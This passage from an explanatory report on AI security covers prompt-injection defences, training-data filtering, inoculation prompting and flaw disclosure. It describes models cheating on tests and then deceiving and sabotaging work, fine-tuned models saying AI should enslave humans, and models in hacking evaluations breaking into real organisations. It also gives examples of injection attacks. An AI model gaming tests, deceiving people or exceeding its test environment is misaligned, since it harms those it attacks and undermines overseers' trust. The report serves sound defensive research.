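2. Another model, which has no access to any tools, reads the notes and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a set of rules.

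An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program was never given the notes. The hidden instruction could still cause the other model to return the attacker's address. The rules deal with this by, for example, blocking the transfer of a confidential file to an address that came from a document strangers can edit, or by requiring the user's approval first.

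An agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL's protection and 84% without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this loss as comparatively modest and CaMeL as much more secure than several simpler defences. It also considers systems in which agents pass information to one another, where an instruction that an attacker plants in a database can spread from one agent to the next.

CaMeL does not depend on a model recognising an attack, so a cleverly worded injection can achieve much less than it would against SecAlign. But somebody has to write CaMeL's rules, and users may stop reading approval requests if they see too many. CaMeL also controls what the assistant does rather than what it writes, so a hidden instruction could still make it summarise a document falsely.

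In December 2025 Google said that a new safeguard for the AI agent in its Chrome browser was partly inspired by CaMeL. The safeguard is a separate model that checks each action the agent proposes and is not given the text of the web page. Chrome did not adopt the whole CaMeL design.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can filter training data both to remove planted documents and to stop a model from learning something dangerous. The second use matters most for downloadable models, because their users can remove the other protections.

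*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The full filter flagged suspicious documents with a quick search for technical terms, then used a classifier to select which of those to remove.

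The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected only by later safety training.

The protection was limited because the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine might therefore look it up. The models were also small, and questions about biology are only a rough measure of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

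In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a related approach on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model with about 3 trillion parameters. It removed material related to cyberattacks because, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company, it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also tested a version without the cuts, which few developers do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test:

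| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes realistic tasks in which the model received a program's source code and a hint about a recently disclosed vulnerability, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The cuts doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57.2-percentage-point gain it would otherwise have made over the previous model.

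Moonshot also filtered its data late in training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and Maier reports that the company removed security data from the middle and final stages of training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the removed material. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because much of it is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The test supplied the source code, much as the biology researchers had supplied missing facts in the prompt.

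Outside tests confirm that the released model is still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new practice networks, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations in June, but by November anyone with enough hardware could download a model with similar hacking skills and train it further on the material Moonshot had left out.

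Moonshot itself reported the filtering, which is strong evidence that this kind of defence reached a product. There is no evidence that *Deep Ignorance* prompted Moonshot to do this, and companies were already filtering training data for similar reasons. In August 2025, the month *Deep Ignorance* came out, OpenAI released downloadable models and said it had reused GPT-4o's filters for dangerous weapons material.

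### Inoculation prompting

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

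One of their control experiments suggested a remedy. They kept the same insecure code but had users ask for it to use in a computer-security class, so writing it no longer implied anything bad about the assistant. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which Tan and one of the other original researchers worked on, turns this into a training method. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they use the model. In one experiment, researchers told the model it was a malicious assistant while training it on the insecure code. When they removed that instruction after training, the model very rarely misbehaved. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

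The model has still learned the behaviour. The researchers could easily bring it back by telling the finished model that it was evil. More worryingly, some of the behaviour also came back when they told the model that it wrote insecure code, or that it wrote secure code. A developer might include an instruction like the one about secure code in a real product.

A separate team including Anthropic researchers published much the same method in the same month. In November 2025 Anthropic tested it on a problem from its own work, in which models trained on programming tasks sometimes learn to cheat on the automatic tests that score them. In Anthropic's experiments, a model that learned to cheat also began to deceive people and sabotage work. When Anthropic stated in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

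Anthropic said it had been using inoculation prompting in the production training of Claude, and recommended the method as a backstop for cheating that other measures miss. This is the most direct evidence that any of these academic ideas reached a company's main product, and it came within weeks of the first papers. The 75–90% reduction comes from an experiment, so it does not show how much the method has improved the Claude models people use.

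### How the ideas travel

Working with companies on joint papers gave academics access to computing power and larger models. StruQ's experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, and SecAlign's flaw became obvious only when the team trained a much larger model and tested it as an agent. Sizhe Chen led all three projects, first at Berkeley and then while holding positions at both Berkeley and Meta. A joint Meta-Berkeley research programme helped pay for the later work. CaMeL's lead researcher, Edoardo Debenedetti, also worked at both ETH Zurich and Google.

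Internships and joint positions like these let a researcher who knows a method's weaknesses fix it inside a company and still publish the result, but the company may gain a say in what the researcher tests or publishes. In this case, the joint team did publish the flaw in its own earlier method.

Companies can gain even more knowledge by hiring researchers, but outsiders see less of it. The OpenAI team behind *IH-Challenge* included Nikhil Kandpal, who had studied deduplication in 2022; Milad Nasr, who had discovered ChatGPT's memorised text while at Google DeepMind; and Sam Toyer, who had led the academic project Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack and defend prompts. OpenAI used data from that game to test both versions of its instruction hierarchy. Researchers who join a company can apply what they know to models that academics never see, but the public may learn about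 this work only if the company lets them publish it.

Open code and data reach the most people. StruQ's code is public, and developers can run AgentDojo on their own agents without asking ETH Zurich. Academics can also now use a new training set from OpenAI. Public release makes mistakes easier to find, but it leaves little record of who uses a method, so academics may never learn that their work protects a product.

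Credit is even harder to assign when teams invent the same method independently. Two teams published inoculation prompting at almost the same time, just as two teams had found the logit-bias attack in 2024. When the method is a defence, the harm from a second discovery is mainly that academics lose credit, which they need to win funding for more work. When companies release a model, they could help by naming the published methods they used. This would give attackers little new information, since the methods are already public.

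## Proposals for a shared reporting system

Any developer can copy a published defence, but a report about a weakness usually reaches only the company the finder writes to, even if its rivals' models share the weakness. In the summer of 2026, a single fault affected four companies. They apparently all knew about it by the end of July, but the public learned of it piece by piece over seven weeks.

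### One fault, four announcements

The security company Irregular tests unreleased models for developers. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Some of the test machines should have been offline but had a working internet connection, and models from four developers used it to break into real organisations. The fault was in the tests rather than the models, but the companies still had to work out whom to tell and when, as they would with a jailbreak that works on several products.

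| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From April | Models break into real systems during Irregular's tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents in its records |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes |
| August 5 | Meta publishes |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account |
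| September 18 | Google confirms three incidents |

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates Anthropic's earliest incidents to April and says that Anthropic told Irregular about them. Anthropic had searched 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a different test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) confirms that it heard from Irregular two days after Anthropic's message. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, is therefore not quite right to say that Irregular told all four companies in late July, or that the incidents happened in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all the relevant companies in late July.

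It is also debatable whether this was one issue. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, all the disclosures concerned the same problem from a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real website, and several developers' models attacked that site. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic described three incidents, which had the open internet connection in common but happened in different scenarios. In one that didn't involve the invented name, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

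Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Google had not commented, so readers had good reason to think only three developers were involved. Irregular also gave no dates or total number of incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had a similar problem in its own tests that summer, published both.

The private warnings worked fairly well. Irregular says it fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement, so the seven weeks of separate statements did not leave the tests open. The affected organisations needed the warnings most urgently, since the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

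Irregular could warn the other developers quickly because it knew who its customers were. Nobody has a similar list of whom to warn about a new jailbreak or prompt injection, and since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to make up for the lack of one.

### Two earlier proposals

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure*, the 2024 proposal by Cattell and colleagues, deals mainly with who decides whether a report is valid. The finder submits examples of inputs and outputs and explains how they conflict with the developer's published account of the model's purpose and limits. The developer checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour counts as a flaw. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the developer would not show the finder.

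One of the paper's sample promises shows why a panel might need such data. A developer states that its malware detector wrongly flags at most one harmless file in 1,000. A customer tests 4,000 harmless files and gets 12 false alarms instead of the expected four. If the promise were true and the customer had picked the files at random, the chance of 12 or more would be below one in 1,000. But the developer can reject the report on the grounds that the customer may have picked unusual files. The panel could then ask for the developer's own figures.

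Cattell and colleagues also try to stop developers from avoiding flaw reports by claiming little in a model's documentation. They propose that if enough people use a model for something its documentation leaves out, that use becomes open to reports, but they do not say how many people would be enough. Once a developer accepts a report, it would keep the examples and rerun them on later versions to check whether the flaw has returned.

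Organisers tested parts of this procedure at the DEF CON security conference in 2024, where participants prepared statistical reports and an independent panel settled disputes. An organised event can show that the procedure is workable, but not that a company would accept an embarrassing ruling.

Under this scheme a report still goes to one developer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), led by Longpre, addresses flaws that carry over from one company's models to another's. It finds that reporting is held back because AI researchers have no habit of reporting flaws, few places accept reports, and outside testers lack legal protection. Stanford CRFM's summary of the proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standardised reports to everyone affected.

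### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues then built and released a common reporting form, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. Longpre's co-authors include CERT/CC staff and Mark Jaycox of Google, who helped explain in 2024 why Google did not pay for jailbreaks.

The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms also differed greatly in length:

| Reporting system | Anonymous reports | Required fields | All fields |
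|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's security bounty | No | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | No | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | 6 | 17–30 |

Anyone reporting the same weakness to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC would have to complete at least 30 required fields, many of them for the same information. Most of the forms record the model's name but have no separate field for its version or for whether the finder used a website or the API, which engineers need to know. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms cover whether the finding is already public, which recipients need to know to judge its urgency.

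Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI or any Chinese developer. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so the team settled on six required fields and made most of the others appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. It also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original sounded as if the finder were admitting to wrongdoing. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

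Suppose a student discovers that hidden text in a calendar invitation can make two companies' assistants send the user's contacts to a stranger. The attack works in 14 of 50 attempts on one assistant and in 6 of 50 on the other. She would report it roughly like this:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions. As far as she knows, the flaw has not yet harmed anyone; somebody with bad intentions could use it; and it does not involve child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI therefore classes it as a vulnerability and adds questions about possible attackers. If she had answered yes to the last question, it would have blocked the report and directed her to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material can be a crime.
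2. She selects both assistants, gives their versions if she knows them, and notes how she had access to them. She can leave out her own name.
3. She marks the harm as a loss of privacy and rates its severity separately for individuals and for society.
4. She describes the flaw, gives both success rates, attaches her test invitations and states that she plans to publish in 90 days.
5. She downloads the finished report as a file that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default. It suggests sending the report to both companies and CERT/CC, and she agrees.

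A third company's assistant might have the same flaw, but FLARE-AI chooses which developers receive the report based on the systems the finder selects. The paper's sample report, on the 2024 logit-bias attack, lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as recipients but not Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable. Someone still has to work out who else is affected. The two companies also have no shared deadline, so if one fixes its assistant within a week and announces the fix, attackers can try the same method on the other.

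The FLARE-AI paper describes a choice of dozens of recipients, but the version released in July delivered reports only to the few that had agreed to take them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). There is no clear public evidence yet of how many people have used it or whether it has led to a repair. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up the response.

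A shorter form will help people who give up because reporting is too much work, but it would not have helped Barton-Cooper, who sent xAI his jailbreak in a single e-mail and got no answer from a human.

### Private sharing among developers

Six large American companies already have a private way to warn one another about risks from their most advanced AI models. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about these risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

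The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, threats such as attempts to break into a company's models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The forum also had to design the agreement so that competitors could share information without breaking antitrust law.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The 2026 brief adds that this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of reports, an example or a resulting repair. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a jailbreak a researcher reports to Anthropic reaches Google, or whether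 companies share their worst problems or only those they have already fixed. The jailbreaks should stay private, but the forum could publish yearly totals and typical delays without helping attackers.

All four companies in the Irregular case belong to the forum. Yet OpenAI credits Irregular with the warning, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions the forum in its announcement. This is weak evidence about how well the agreement works, because the companies may have used it without saying so, and it may not cover a fault in a supplier's test.

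The forum wants to bring in other developers and explore sharing information with governments. For now, academics depend on the company they contact to pass on their findings.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation outside the companies to do this work. It would have four jobs:

- accept reports all year round from people whose identity it has checked;
- grade each jailbreak by a common standard, with help from outside specialists;
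- notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo of limited length;
- help finders publish afterwards, pay them from a fund that developers would supply, and publish statistics for each model.

In the student's case, the clearinghouse could test other companies' assistants and set one publication date for everyone. Unlike the process CNAS proposed after the Fable 5 dispute, it would not give government agencies control over disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as a first step towards such a clearinghouse, but someone would have to pay for permanent staff who can reproduce attacks and keep pressing companies for an answer.

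The statistics would include how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Hardly any of this is public now. The numbers could mislead, because people find more weaknesses in models they test more. If finders reported 30 jailbreaks after 3,000 hours on one model and five after 100 hours on another, the first would have six times as many reports, but the second would have been five times as easy to break. Without an estimate of the hours, developers that invite testing could look worse than they should.

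### Objections

A clearinghouse would hold attacks on many companies' models, some of them still working, so criminals and foreign governments would have good reason to break into it. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger, which is partly why FLARE-AI does not store reports. But sending each report to many recipients is also risky. If each of ten recipients had a 1% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which helped develop FLARE-AI.

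A clearinghouse could reduce the damage from a break-in by deleting dangerous answers as soon as specialists had graded them. The shared collections of jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host would be harder to protect, because developers would need them for as long as they kept training new classifiers.

Companies may also see little reason to join. They would help pay for the bounties, lose control over how the severity of a finding is described, and have their repair times published beside their rivals'. In return, they would hear early about attacks first found on other models, but forum members can already get some of this information privately.

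However, a clearinghouse could send a company a report, and publish a general account when the embargo ended, without the company's consent. It could have told the public that xAI had not answered a report about chemical weapons, though it could not have forced xAI to fix anything. Such publicity would probably work best on companies that sell to businesses and governments, whose customers ask about security.

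Legal liability is a harder problem, because victims could use the clearinghouse's dated record to sue a developer that had ignored a warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies worry about such lawsuits, citing OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the bill. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or legal claims.

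The same record would make it riskier for a company to ignore a report, because it could no longer claim that it never received one. Lawmakers could encourage companies to join by giving some protection to those that fix a reported weakness before the embargo ends. Finders would also need protection, because the clearinghouse would know their names and many of them would have broken a developer's usage policy to find the jailbreak.

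Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not discuss downloadable models, and an embargo cannot get existing copies of those fixed. A clearinghouse could still warn the companies that host such a model and ask the developer to train the next version against the attack. If the same jailbreak worked on hosted models, it would make sense to keep the jailbreak secret until those models were protected. After that, users of the downloadable model would benefit from knowing that its safeguards fail, but publishing the exact method would mainly help people who want to misuse the model. The published repair time for such a model could cover only the next version.

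### What governments require

Existing government rules mainly cover harm that has already occurred and vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Longpre and colleagues note that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems. This duty would not normally apply to a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it, because no incident has occurred. FLARE-AI does not format its reports for any particular regulator, including the EU's AI Office.

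Two other EU laws deal with vulnerabilities before they cause harm. The NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to have a process for coordinated disclosure, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers. A data leak in an AI application fits these laws easily, but a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon fits them less clearly, because the explanation does not compromise the software or its users' data.

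US President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the Treasury leads it, companies take part voluntarily, and its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It is very different from what Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, and it was not designed to receive jailbreaks. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become parts of the same reporting system, but the order did not connect them.

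The order also encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, stresses that the order does not require early access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5, so developers had reason to doubt that their cooperation would remain voluntary.

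The Frontier Model Forum accepts that governments may require incident reports but wants precise definitions and enough time to investigate. It also argues that sharing information privately with other companies should not automatically trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members would benefit from these limits, but the point about sharing is reasonable, since a company might otherwise keep a minor finding to itself to avoid a formal investigation.

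The Irregular case showed how little the public can learn without a clear duty to report. In a letter dated August 7, Senator Blunt Rochester asked Meta whether it had told any federal agency about its incident and called for federal disclosure obligations (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Later that month, The Record reported that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified a regulator.
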